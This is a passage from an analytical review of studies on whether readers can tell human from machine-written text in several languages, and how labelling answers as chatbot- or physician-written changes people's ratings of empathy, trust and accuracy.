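Much of what the participants learned was to stop trusting false cues. They found the human passage easier to read in only about 30% of pairs, yet they tended to assume that the more readable passage was human. Without feedback, their odds of being right were almost eight times as high when they found the human passage more readable. With feedback the ratio fell to 3.4, so feedback weakened the habit of inferring the author from the quality but didn't remove it. Participants without feedback also seemed to expect machines to write stiff, formal prose, and did better when the machine's passage was written that way.

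Feedback also made participants' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Participants without feedback were right less than half the time when they were most certain, whereas those who received it had good reason to be confident. Feedback is useful for a teacher who wants to avoid accusing students wrongly, but it makes raters in a blind evaluation harder to keep blind because they learn the right answers as they go.

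Explanations might teach readers faster than answers alone. Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, built a detector called TELL that highlights passages and gives a reason for each. They trained it partly on comments from Russell's experts, then compared its explanations with the experts' comments on 200 other articles from the same set. TELL's explanations won 72.3% of the comparisons on qualities such as concreteness and plausibility.

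However, the judges were five language models, and TELL's explanations were about a quarter longer, so people might not share the preference. A plausible explanation can also be wrong, as the non-experts' rules about fancy words were. Creo and Ranganath propose TELL as a teaching tool but have not tested whether people who read its explanations get better at judging texts. They also warn that explanations can lead users to accept a wrong verdict.

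### Will the skill last?

Annotator 3's experience suggests that readers have to keep up with new models, and Creo and Ranganath note that many software detectors also need retraining as new models appear. When they looked at some of TELL's errors themselves, they often could not find any specific sign of who had written the text. Some machine-written texts may contain nothing that even a highly trained reader could point to.

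A test with a newer model gives more encouraging results. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026) gave a student 120 introductions to linguistics papers, half written by the papers' authors and half by Claude Opus 4.8. The student first received a guide to how such introductions build an argument and a summary of what the models tend to do. Model-written introductions nearly always describe the field, identify a gap in earlier work and then present the new study, while 28% of the human introductions left out at least one of these steps. The student judged 108 of the 120 correctly, with a true positive rate of 90%, a false positive rate of 10% and a d′ of about 2.6. The student gave the structure of the argument as a reason for 118 introductions and the style for only 15.

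This looks like a skill that a briefing could teach, and it might still work after a model's favourite words change. But only one person took the test, and no unbriefed reader judged the same texts for comparison. The summary also drew on the collection that supplied the test introductions, which gave the student an advantage that a reader of fresh texts would not have. The student caught all 30 of the introductions Claude wrote from a prompt that described the expected structure, and 24 of the 30 it wrote from a plain prompt.

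Language models have become much better at recognising machine-written text, which shows that text from the newest models still contains recognisable signs. When Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o the guide based on their experts' cues, it caught at most 3.3% of the round-five articles. In November 2026, a team that includes all three of them reported in *Frontier models need only one text* that Gemini 4 Carbon, without any guide, caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged about one human text in 10,000 (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). The explanations that such models gave for their verdicts also matched traits of AI writing that earlier researchers had described.

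People may miss differences that a model can detect, as with the GPT-5 answers that Zhao and colleagues collected. Human experts may also need to learn several styles at once. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could identify the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so each company's models still write in a recognisable way. An editor who knows one company's style well may still misjudge another's, as Annotator 2 did with Claude.

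## Human and machine answers side by side in nine languages

Russell and colleagues tested experts on American journalism. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied how well people can identify human writing in other languages and other kinds of text. They took 16 collections of human writing in nine languages, including news, forum answers, school essays, tweets and Wikipedia entries, and had 11 language models write machine versions. The main models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. Nineteen students and researchers who work with language models judged which texts were human, nearly always in their native language.

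The raters were right 87.6% of the time on average. That average counts all 21 tests equally, though some had 100 examples and one had 1,000. Counting every example equally lowers it to about 85%. Few tests came out near the average. Accuracy was 97% or higher in 11 tests and about 50% in two. Sixteen of the tests had only one rater, so an apparent difference between two languages may be a difference between two people.

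Wang and colleagues chose raters who knew the models well because they wanted to find the upper limit of human ability. Most studies of chatbots use less practised raters. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* lists a test in which 63 German university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones.

### Four ways to ask who wrote a text

The raters worked in four formats. The last column of the table gives the accuracy that signal detection theory predicts for a reader with a d′ of 1.

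| What the rater sees | What the rater decides | Accuracy by guessing | Accuracy at d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text | Human or machine | 50% | 69% |
| Two texts, exactly one of them human | Which one is human | 50% | 76% |
| Two texts, each human or machine | First, second, both or neither human | 25% | 48% |
| Three texts, exactly one of them human | Which one is human | 33% | 63% |

When exactly one of two texts is human-written, telling which one is easier than judging a single text, because the reader only has to pick the one that seems less artificial. Someone who sees a single text must decide how much artificiality is too much, and a dry subject can make any author sound like a machine. If both texts in a pair cover the same subject, the dryness affects them equally.

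The theory also predicts a gain from the second text itself. The gap between the two impressions is d′ on average, and it varies only √2 times as much as a single impression does. If Φ is the reverse of the function z, so that it turns a position on the bell curve back into a share, then

accuracy on single texts = Φ(d′/2)

accuracy on pairs = Φ(d′/√2)

The first formula assumes that the reader puts the threshold halfway between the two curves.

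Wang and colleagues found single texts harder to judge than pairs, as the theory predicts, but they compared different kinds of text. In Russian, accuracy was 100% on pairs of news articles and 80% on single summaries of academic papers. A reader who gets 80% of single texts right should get about 88% of pairs right, so showing texts in pairs explains perhaps 8 of the 20 percentage points, and the rest must come from the different kinds of text.

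The more complicated formats did not lower accuracy. On Chinese school essays, one rater got 98% of the simple pairs right, and three raters averaged 97% when either, both or neither of the essays could be human. In theory, someone who scores 98% on simple pairs should get only about 86% on the harder version. But the machine's essays tended to open with the word "title" and then the title itself, which the human essays didn't do, so raters could identify nearly every text by this one sign in either format.

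### Why forum answers were easy and tweets were not

| Texts | Format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on Zhihu, a Chinese forum | Pair | 98–100% |
| Summaries of peer reviews, English | Pair | 99.8% |
| Government reports, Chinese | Three texts | 97.2% |
| News, Hindi | Pair | 85.2% |
| Wikipedia, Kazakh | Pair | 79.7% |
| Wikipedia, Vietnamese | Pair | 50.7% |
| Tweets, Arabic | Single text | 50.1% |

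On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, many people told personal stories, vented, insulted somebody or wandered off the question. Their answers ranged from extremely short to extremely long. The models wrote orderly, helpful answers with bullet points and bold subheadings. The contrast was also sharper because the prompt described a rational and analytical Zhihu user for the model to imitate, and many real users don't fit that description.

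An earlier test on Zhihu gave a similar result. In *Who Said That?* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), two people who knew chatbots well judged 100 pairs of answers and were right 96.5% of the time. However, the machine answers came from accounts that Zhihu's detector had flagged several times, so obvious cases were probably overrepresented.

Tweets leave much less room for clues. The models used the right vocabulary for each Arabic dialect, so word choice did not help, although Qwen2 sometimes mixed dialects or inserted foreign words. The 50.1% accuracy also needs careful interpretation, because two thirds of the 900 tweets were machine-written and a rater who called every tweet machine-written would have scored 67%. The actual rater recognised 64% of the human tweets, which implies about 43% of the machine-written ones. A true positive rate of 43% and a false positive rate of 36% give a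 d′ of about 0.2, slightly better than guessing. Showing tweets in pairs would have raised accuracy only to about 55%.

Even with pairs to compare, the Vietnamese rater could not tell Wikipedia introductions from GPT-4o's versions. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that models learn from Wikipedia, especially in languages with little other text, and often memorise it. That should have made Kazakh, which has even less text online, at least as hard, but two raters got about 80% of the Kazakh pairs right. GPT-4o's Kazakh had repetitive sentence endings and few dates and numbers, and it often flattered its subject, so the model's skill in the language may matter more than whether it has seen the articles. The Vietnamese pairs may also have been hard to tell apart because Wikipedia requires the neutral tone that chatbots use anyway, and because the prompt set the length to match the original.

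These differences matter a great deal for blind ratings. Suppose again that suspicion lowers an answer's rating by 0.8 points. Raters who recognise sources as well as the Zhihu raters did would lower the machine's average by about 0.75 points relative to the human average, while a rater who did as well as the one who judged the Arabic tweets would lower it by 0.06.

### What gave the machine away

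Wang and colleagues sum up the raters' notes in five features:

- Human texts contained more concrete detail, such as names, dates, exact places, phone numbers and sources. The machine's stayed general.
- Human texts had more regional, cultural and religious detail. Hindi journalists used idioms and Urdu words, for example, while the model kept to standard Hindi.
- Human texts varied more in length, structure and mood. The machine's followed a formula and stayed neutral or cheerful.
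- Machine texts had tidy formatting, with bullet points, short sections and Markdown, a notation in which asterisks mark bold type and number signs mark headings. Human texts had typing errors and hashtags.
- Machine texts in other languages sometimes contained stray English.

The five cues do not include vocabulary, which Russell's experts mentioned most. Words such as "delve" are specific to English, whereas a lack of concrete detail can appear in any language.

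Some features pointed different ways in different collections. In one set of Arabic news, the human articles contained occasional English terms, while the machine's were entirely in Arabic. For Arabic summaries, the rater thought the machine's versions were more informative because people left out key points or added their own opinions. Some machine-written Japanese articles had typing errors and garbled sentences. A reader who learned the list on one collection and applied it to another would sometimes misidentify the author.

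Length was a strong clue in some collections. Human-written government reports were usually longer than machine-written ones, and the rater mostly made mistakes when the lengths were similar. Researchers can control length much more easily than cultural knowledge.

### Bullets, Markdown and how the human text was collected

The formatting cue may have little to do with how people write. Wang and colleagues concede that human texts may appear as large plain blocks because of how they were collected and converted. A news site shows an article with paragraphs, subheadings and links, but a program that copies the words into a dataset often drops these. The model's text keeps its layout because it comes directly from the model. A rater who picks the plain block as human can therefore be right because of how the text was collected rather than how its author wrote it.

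In the largest set of Arabic news, the main clue was that each human article was one continuous block of text, while GPT-4o's were divided into sections. The rater noticed no consistent difference in themes or storytelling, yet got 92.7% of the pairs right. The researchers removed references and Markdown symbols from the human-written Kazakh texts during preparation.

Accuracy may be lower when researchers remove such clues from both the human and the machine text. Wang and colleagues deleted line breaks and other obvious formatting from the Japanese news articles, and accuracy was 62%, compared with 88% to 100% on news pairs in Arabic, Italian and Russian. (They also give a figure of 86.4% for the Japanese news, but their overall average of 87.6% is correct only if the figure is 62%.) Different raters and languages may explain part of the gap. Milička and colleagues also cleaned the formatting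 from their Czech pairs, and their participants, who were not specialists in language models, did little better than chance without feedback.

Even without formatting, a text can still contain clues that people miss. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a Japanese web survey in which participants recognised human text only 31.5% of the time, while a statistical analysis of style reached 99.8% on the same material.

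Bulleted and numbered lists are probably also a clue, though a weaker one than these datasets suggest. Cui and colleagues found some form of enumeration in 76% of the machine's answers on Zhihu and 18% of the human ones. They also counted words such as "firstly" and "lastly", which remain when somebody copies the text. By those figures, an enumeration multiplies the odds that a machine wrote the answer by about four. If half the answers were human, about one in five answers with an enumeration would be human. The way they selected the machine answers may have exaggerated the difference.

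### Prompts that hide the cues

Wang and colleagues then tried to remove the cues by asking the raters to write new prompts based on what they had noticed. Some prompts asked for names and dates or forbade bullet points, and one Arabic prompt asked for a single paragraph with uneven spacing. The same models wrote new texts, and the same raters repeated 13 of the tests.

With better prompts, average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 72.5%. The first figure covers all 21 tests and the second only the 13 that the raters repeated, but those 13 had started at about 88%, so the comparison is fair. If we treat both averages as results for pairs, d′ fell by half, from about 1.7 to 0.85. A 0.8-point penalty for suspected answers would then lower the machine's average rating, relative to the human one, by 0.26 points instead of 0.48, which roughly halves the possible distortion.

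| Texts | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic news, larger set | 92.7% | 52.0% |
| Arabic news, smaller set | 100% | 66.0% |
| Hindi news | 85.2% | 66.0% |
| Italian news by GPT-4o | 100% | 85.0% |
| Russian news | 100% | 86.5% |
| Zhihu answers | 99.7% | 94.3% |

The Hindi result comes closest to a test of formatting alone. The old prompt, as Wang and colleagues quote it, already included both the headline and the original article, although they attribute the drop to giving the model the article. The main change was a request for only plain text in Hindi, which would remove Markdown and stray English. Most of the other prompts changed several things at once, so their results don't show which cue mattered most.

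The models still lacked cultural knowledge and varied too little in length, structure and mood. Asked in Kazakh about Stephen King's novel *It*, GPT-4o credited the book to a prominent Kazakh author and invented a plot. Machine-written Arabic tweets about bad experiences tended to turn to optimism and new beginnings. The English peer-review summaries no longer had headings, but their paragraphs were still nearly equal in length and in a fixed order, and the rater considered the gap with human writing fully closed in only 2 of 200 cases.

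That last figure comes from a survey that ran alongside the repeat tests, in which raters said whether the new texts had closed the gap. I trust it less than the accuracy figures because the raters who judged the new texts had also written the prompts. Raters also disagreed with each other when three of them judged the same 200 essays. Two saw no improvement in about 40% of the essays, and the third saw none in 66%.

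The new prompts also created new cues. Russian summaries that had to cite other research kept citing Smith and Jones, and Arabic articles that had to include phone numbers used 123456789. But raters needed time to notice such habits. The Italian rater spotted the stock opening sentences after 10 to 20 articles, the scarcity of passive verbs after about 100, and each model's own style only after more than 200. Someone who scores a dozen answers in a chatbot study will not see that many, so accuracy in these long tests probably overstates how often such a rater would recognise the source.

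### Which texts the raters preferred

Ten raters (five for Chinese, three for Russian and two for Arabic) also chose the text they liked best. They could pick the human text, the machine text from the original prompt, the machine text from the new prompt, or none. They picked the human text about half the time.

Raters picked the human text more often than the average machine version, although Wang and colleagues describe the result as an even split between human and machine. Two of the three texts were machine-written, so a rater who liked all three equally would pick the human text a third of the time and a machine text two thirds of the time. These raters picked the human text half the time.

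Preferences varied widely around the average. Most raters preferred the human text for Chinese forum answers and school essays. They found the human essays more sincere and coherent, and disliked the abstract phrases and lecturing tone of the machine-written ones. The Russian and Arabic raters tended to prefer the machine text, most clearly for summaries.

A separate set of 100 Zhihu questions concerned breakups, divorce, depression and similar troubles. Wang and colleagues had expected the human answers to be more empathetic, but they report that three of the four raters preferred the machine's (elsewhere in the paper they count only two). The remaining rater rejected both human and machine answers in 22% of cases. The raters said some Zhihu users had replied with spite and prejudice. Since raters recognised nearly every machine answer in the main Zhihu test, they probably recognised many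 of these too and liked them anyway. But the human answers came from anonymous strangers on a forum, so we can't tell from this how the machine would compare with a counsellor or a friend.

### Recognition and preference

From these results, Wang and colleagues conclude that people favour machine-written text particularly when they cannot tell who wrote it. The differences between collections give this some support. Raters correctly identified the source of nearly all the Chinese texts and mostly preferred the human ones, while they found it almost impossible to tell human and machine-written Arabic tweets apart and leaned towards the machine-written ones.

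Raters favoured the machine most clearly in the summaries, even though some raters could usually tell which ones were machine-written. The Arabic rater recognised 82% of them when shown pairs, and the Russian rater recognised 80% when shown single texts, which is much better than members of the public do.

Everyone who took the original recognition test on the Zhihu answers scored at least 97%, but in the preference study one rater chose the human answer 7 times out of 300 and another chose it 284 times. Nearly perfect recognition by everyone cannot explain such a difference. The raters' reasons had more to do with taste. One disliked the harsh and sarcastic tone of many human answers, while others valued first-hand experience.

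Poor writing could also produce the overall pattern without any prejudice against machines, since hollow, formulaic essays are easy to recognise as machine-written and easy to dislike. The Chinese, Russian and Arabic collections differ in language, genre and raters, with only two to five raters per language, so any of these could account for the differences in preference. A better test, which Wang and colleagues leave for future work, would compare each rater's choices within one collection on texts whose source they recognised with their choices on the rest.

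Two other studies avoid some of these problems. Chein and colleagues, whose participants all read English, found that participants who were better at telling AI texts from human ones were less inclined to share the AI texts. This fits the idea that people like a text less when they recognize it as AI-written, but people who notice more about a text may also be harder to please.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), trained writers and language models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, and readers compared them in blind pairs. When the models were given ordinary prompts, the 28 readers who had studied creative writing chose the machine's passage as better written only about 27% of the time, and they liked a passage less the more confidently a detection program flagged it as machine-written.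 The 516 other readers, all college-educated, chose the machine's passage about 57% of the time and did not mark down passages that the program flagged.

The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. The trained readers now chose the machine's passages 58% of the time, and the detection program flagged 3% of them instead of 97%. So within one task, the trained readers chose the machine's text more often as it became harder to recognise. But the extra training also removed clichés, which readers may dislike whoever wrote them, and nobody asked the readers to guess the source. General readers also chose the machine's passages more often, 70% of the time instead of 57%, although detectable text had not put them off before. This suggests that they found the writing itself better.

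## Doctors' and chatbots' answers with the authors swapped

Swapping the authors named on the same texts shows how much readers' preferences depend on the writing and how much on the named author. In 2025, one group did this with answers from one of the best-known comparisons of doctors and chatbots.

### Answers from a medical forum

For *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), Ayers, Poliak and colleagues took 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer strangers for free, and put them to ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release. Three health professionals from a team of five read each question with the physician's answer and ChatGPT's side by side in random order. They chose the better answer and scored both from 1 to 5.

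The raters preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. ChatGPT's answers averaged 4.13 for quality and 3.65 for empathy, while the physicians' averaged 3.26 and 2.15. ChatGPT's answers were also longer, averaging 211 words against the physicians' 52, and a quarter of the physicians' answers had 17 words or fewer. When someone described pain and bleeding near the tailbone, one physician suggested only that it was an infected cyst and that the person should see a doctor. ChatGPT described several possible causes and recommended a cold pack in the meantime.

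Physicians' longer answers did better. ChatGPT won only 62% of the time against the longest quarter of them. But that quarter included answers as short as about 62 words, so many were probably still much shorter than ChatGPT's.

Later studies mostly favour the chatbot too. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 comparisons from 2023 and 2024, 14 of them blind. A chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy in 13 of the 15. Across the studies that could be pooled, ChatGPT led by an average of 0.87 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen chatbot answer would beat a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time. Individual results ranged from 0.99 standard deviations in favour of dermatologists to 2.08 in favour of the chatbot. The forum study's result, 1.91, was the second-largest lead for the chatbot, so it is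 a poor guide to the typical result.

Clinicians wrote to their own patients in only two of the 15 studies, and in one of them they did better than the chatbot. In another study, by Soroudi and colleagues, ChatGPT no longer had a significant lead when it answered briefly, but that study was small.

*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* tested two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on health questions from Reddit. Here too, the forum physicians' replies received more negative ratings than the chatbots' in every respect except references.

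### Could the raters tell?

Ayers and colleagues removed giveaway phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", but they do not report checking whether raters could still tell who wrote each answer. An answer four times as long as the one beside it would have been an easy clue.

Such editing may achieve little. In a Hannover study, *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) used a similar procedure on 70 questions sent to a drug information centre, nearly all by physicians. Each of three raters identified ChatGPT's answer at least 69 times out of 70 and preferred the physicians' answers in at least 97% of cases.

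Suspicion can't explain most of that preference. The raters gave the physicians a median of 5 for quality and ChatGPT a median of 2, a gap several times larger than the label effects researchers have measured. They also found factual errors in 33 to 56% of ChatGPT's answers and only 6 to 17% of the physicians'. But a dislike of machines could partly explain why two raters scored ChatGPT one point lower for language.

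The forum study's raters may have recognised ChatGPT as easily, but they still preferred it. Recognising it could have lowered their scores, if they marked a machine down, or raised them, if they wanted it to do well because they had also co-written the study.

Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, took ten patients' questions and one clinician's answers from medical records. They asked ChatGPT to reply in about the same number of words as the clinician, so that length wouldn't reveal the source. They also corrected the clinician's typing errors and deleted ChatGPT's advice to consult the patient's own clinician. Then 392 members of the American public each judged whether the clinician or ChatGPT had written each of ten answers. They knew that five came from each source, and they earned a bonus for correct guesses.

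They recognised 65.5% of the chatbot's answers and 65.1% of the clinician's, which gives a d′ of about 0.8. The two figures are close partly because of the instructions, since anyone who sorts ten answers into five and five makes equally many mistakes of each kind. Accuracy ranged from 49% on one question to 86% on another. When a patient asked how to lower their blood sugar, the clinician mentioned a government prevention programme and group classes at the YMCA, concrete details of the kind that Wang's raters took as a sign of a human author. Matching length therefore helps to keep raters blind but leaves other clues.

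### Four combinations of author and label

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, reused 65 of the 195 forum questions with both sets of answers. Each of 1,454 online participants read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient and rated the answer from 1 to 5. The researchers randomly varied both the actual source and the stated source. In this crossed design, every actual source appeared with every label, so some participants read a chatbot's answer labelled as a physician's and others read the reverse.

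| Actual source | Stated source | Empathy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Physician | 3.65 | 3.94 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.58 |
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.12 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.33 | 2.76 |

To find the effect of the actual source, we compare answers that have the same label. For empathy, the chatbot's answers lead by

3.30 − 2.33 = 0.97 under the chatbot label

3.65 − 2.58 = 1.07 under the physician label

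or 1.02 points on average. The label effect is smaller. The physician label adds

3.65 − 3.30 = 0.35 to the chatbot's answers

2.58 − 2.33 = 0.25 to the physicians' answers

or 0.30 on average. For trust, the chatbot's answers gain 0.82 points and the physician label adds 0.36, whichever pair we compare.

The label mattered less for ratings of the information's quality, adding just under 0.2 points. That makes sense, because readers can judge information partly from the text, while trust depends more on who wrote it.

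The reported test statistics imply a 95% interval for the label effect of roughly 0.13 to 0.47 points for empathy and 0.20 to 0.52 for trust. Ruben and colleagues call the effect on empathy large, but in points it is modest. They appear to have compared average ratings for 60 questions rather than individual people's ratings. Averaging removes much of the disagreement between readers, so a given difference looks larger relative to the remaining variation.

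The size of the chatbot's advantage is less certain than the table suggests. In a separate comparison of the same answers, the paper gives average empathy scores of 3.25 for the chatbot and 2.60 for the physicians, a lead of only 0.65. These can't be weighted averages of the four groups' scores, because both chatbot groups scored above 3.25 and both physician groups below 2.60. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. In both sets of figures, the chatbot's lead is larger than the effect of the label.

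### What it means that the effects add up

There was no clear sign of an interaction, which would mean that the label matters more for one kind of answer than for the other. The chatbot label lowered empathy ratings by 0.35 points for ChatGPT's warm answers and by 0.25 for the physicians' blunt ones. A larger drop for the warm answers would fit the idea that sympathy from a machine might seem insincere, but the difference of 0.10 is well within chance. For trust, the difference is zero.

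The study therefore gives little sign that sympathetic phrases lose their effect when readers believe a machine wrote them. It can't rule out a moderate interaction, though, because the 95% interval for the difference of 0.10 runs from about −0.2 to 0.4.

If the effects simply add up, labelling every answer correctly would cut the chatbot's lead in empathy from 1.02 points to 0.72, and its lead in trust from 0.82 to 0.46. Raters who knew who wrote each of these answers would therefore still rate the chatbot higher on both, but by a smaller margin than raters who had no idea.

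In a blind evaluation whose raters can partly guess the source, the lead falls somewhere in between. The 0.8-point penalty used so far came from named poets and a seven-point scale, and 0.3 is a better starting value for medical answers on a five-point scale. With raters like those of Nov and colleagues, whose true positive rate was about 31 percentage points above their false positive rate, suspicion would lower the machine's rating by 0.09 points relative to the humans'. With the readers of the retina answers, it would lower the rating by 0.20 points, compared with 0.53 under the 0.8-point penalty. Raters who always recognise the machine would take off the full 0.3, which is small compared with the forum study's lead of 1.5 but enough to decide a close comparison.

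These estimates assume that suspecting who wrote an answer has the same effect on ratings as being told. A label may have less effect than a suspicion, because readers can disbelieve it. Ruben and colleagues checked whether participants remembered the stated author, which doesn't show that they believed it. Someone who sees "physician" above a long, even-tempered answer may still suspect that ChatGPT wrote it. If the label changed the beliefs of only half the readers, the effect of believing it would be about 0.6 points rather than 0.3.

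### Who dropped out of the analysis

Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and kept the 1,454 who passed an attention check, summarised the patient's question accurately and correctly identified the stated author. Of those kept, only 476 had seen the chatbot label and 978 had seen the physician label. If the two groups had started the same size and lost people at the same rate, a split this uneven would almost never occur by chance.

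The paper says that the researchers assigned participants randomly, but it gives neither the ratio nor the number of exclusions in each group. Two simple possibilities lead to very different conclusions:

| Assignment to chatbot and physician labels | Kept with chatbot label | Kept with physician label |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (1,242 and 1,242) | 38% | 79% |
| One to two (828 and 1,656) | 57% | 59% |

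An assignment ratio of one to two fits the numbers well and would not undermine the label effect, provided that the researchers used the same ratio on both recruitment websites. Equal assignment would be more worrying, because it would mean that about half of the otherwise careful readers with a chatbot label failed to name the chatbot as the stated author.

The instructions described a forum called AskDocs, so someone who missed the label would probably answer "physician" and pass the check only in the physician group. The chatbot group would then consist of people who had noticed the label, while the physician group would include many who hadn't. If people who notice labels also rate more harshly, the chatbot group's scores would be lower even if the label had no effect.

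This could produce the whole 0.30 points only if those who noticed rated answers about 0.6 points lower than those who didn't. That is a large difference, but a smaller one could still exaggerate the label effect. Warm answers may also have persuaded some readers that the chatbot label was wrong. If those readers then named a physician, the check would have removed the people who liked the answers most.

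A mismatch between label and text does not seem to have caused many exclusions. The final sample contains 749 people with a true label and 705 with a false one, a difference that chance could easily produce. Uneven exclusions do not account for the chatbot's advantage either, since 721 people read its answers and 733 read a physician's. The label effect will remain in doubt until the researchers publish how many people started in each group.

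### Structured and unhurried answers

Ruben and colleagues also wanted to know what in the text made readers feel understood. Eleven trained students rated the answers on 13 features, using a three-point scale, without knowing who had written them or that any came from a chatbot. The table gives the average scores for some of these features, with the difference in standard deviations (d).

| Feature | Chatbot | Physician | d |
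|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attention and active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Structured response | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Validation of feelings or concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Medical jargon | 1.28 | 1.28 | −0.01 |
| Impression of hurry | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |

The largest difference was in how hurried the answers seemed. A volunteer who types two sentences between other tasks may well be in a hurry, and even an unhurried two-sentence reply can look rushed next to one of 211 words. Since the researchers did not hold length constant, length could account for much of this difference and some of the others.

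Structure here means step-by-step guidance and a clear breakdown of what to do. Russell's experts treated tidy formatting as a sign of machine writing, but in these answers structure goes with high ratings. Structure may therefore make raters both suspect a machine and like the answer more. A researcher who rewrote every answer as plain prose to hide its source might also remove something patients value.

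Physicians' answers were rated more empathetic when they had more structure and encouraged follow-up more. The chatbot's answers were rated more empathetic when they were warmer, less hurried and more collaborative in their language, but structure made no clear difference. So the chatbot's lead in empathy probably comes more from its warmth and apparent patience than from its structure. These are correlations across about 65 answers of each kind, and a study that edited one feature at a time would be a better test.

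### Messages from a patient's own clinic

Patients may expect something different from their own clinic than from forum physicians, who write to strangers. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Each received up to three imagined exchanges over three weeks, about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Physicians wrote one set of replies. GPT-3.5 wrote the other, which physicians minimally corrected. Each reply came with a statement that the clinician had written it, a statement that AI had written it, or no statement.

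The pattern was the same as for the forum answers, but the effects were smaller. On a five-point scale, answers written by AI scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction and 0.43 higher for the feeling of being cared for. Answers labelled as human scored 0.13 points higher for satisfaction than answers labelled as AI (95% interval 0.05 to 0.22). The label's effect showed no sign of depending on who had actually written the answer. The label also mattered no more for the possible cancer than for the refill, although the researchers had expected patients to accept AI more readily for minor matters.

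| Study | Rating | Gain from AI authorship | Gain from a human label | AI's lead with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruben and colleagues | Empathy | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Ruben and colleagues | Trust | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Cavalier and colleagues | Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The Duke study's estimate of AI's advantage rests on only three pairs of replies. The study may have found a smaller label effect because it used a different rating. The effect may also be smaller because the researchers did not limit their analysis to people who remembered the label, and anyone who overlooked it would pull the effect towards zero.

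Unlike the forum experiment, the Duke study also had a group that saw no label. Satisfaction in that group was 0.09 points higher than with an AI label and did not differ significantly from satisfaction with a human label. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients assume a human author unless told otherwise, but they did not ask participants who they thought had written the message. If they are right, an unlabelled message in a patient's inbox raises little suspicion, and patients rate it much as they would a clinician's.

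Raters in a blind chatbot evaluation, who may know that the study is about AI, have much more reason than the Duke patients did to suspect that a machine wrote an answer.

### Inaccurate answers, and physicians who know the source

High ratings for empathy and trust are weak evidence that medical advice is right. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where physicians reply to patients. Four physicians judged the accuracy of each answer, and the researchers sorted 56% into a high-accuracy group and 44% into a low-accuracy group. One patient had asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor on the website said no and described a drainage tube, while GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to.

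The answers from all sources averaged 40 to 47 words. When 98 members of the public guessed who had written them, they were right about half the time, and they were as confident when wrong as when right. Another 96 people rated the answers without labels:

| Answer | Called valid | Trust (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
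| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants trusted the low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors'. They also found both kinds of GPT-3 answer easier to understand, which may explain part of their trust. The raters lacked the knowledge to notice the mistakes and weren't misled about the author, so blind rating can't fix this.

In a third experiment, each of 100 people read at the start of the survey that all the answers came from a doctor, from AI or from a doctor assisted by AI. This statement had little effect on most ratings. The doctor label raised trust in the high-accuracy GPT-3 answers compared with either of the other labels, but made no significant difference to trust in the low-accuracy ones. Shekar and colleagues conclude that a trusted source and an accurate answer combine to raise trust. But with only about 33 people per label, a real effect could easily be significant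 for one group of answers and not for another. The larger studies by Ruben and Cavalier tested directly for an interaction and found none.

Physicians reacted more strongly to the source. Among six who rated the answers without labels, ratings of GPT-3 and the doctors did not differ significantly in accuracy, strength or completeness. Three others who knew the source rated GPT-3 significantly lower on every measure. For accuracy and completeness, the gap between GPT-3 and the doctors clearly depended on whether the raters knew the source.

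Expertise apparently does not protect raters from the influence of a label, but the two conditions used different physicians, and the statistical tests treated the 150 answers, not the nine raters, as the sample. Three physicians who happened to be strict about GPT-3's particular faults would produce the same result. To settle the question, the same physicians would need to rate comparable answers with and without labels.

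If knowing the source did make these physicians harsher, that also affects the study's warning about inaccurate advice, because the four physicians who sorted GPT-3's answers by accuracy knew that a machine had written them. An answer counted as low-accuracy even if three of the four said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so some of the advice that the public was found to trust too much may have been sound.

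## Labels on emotional support and personal messages

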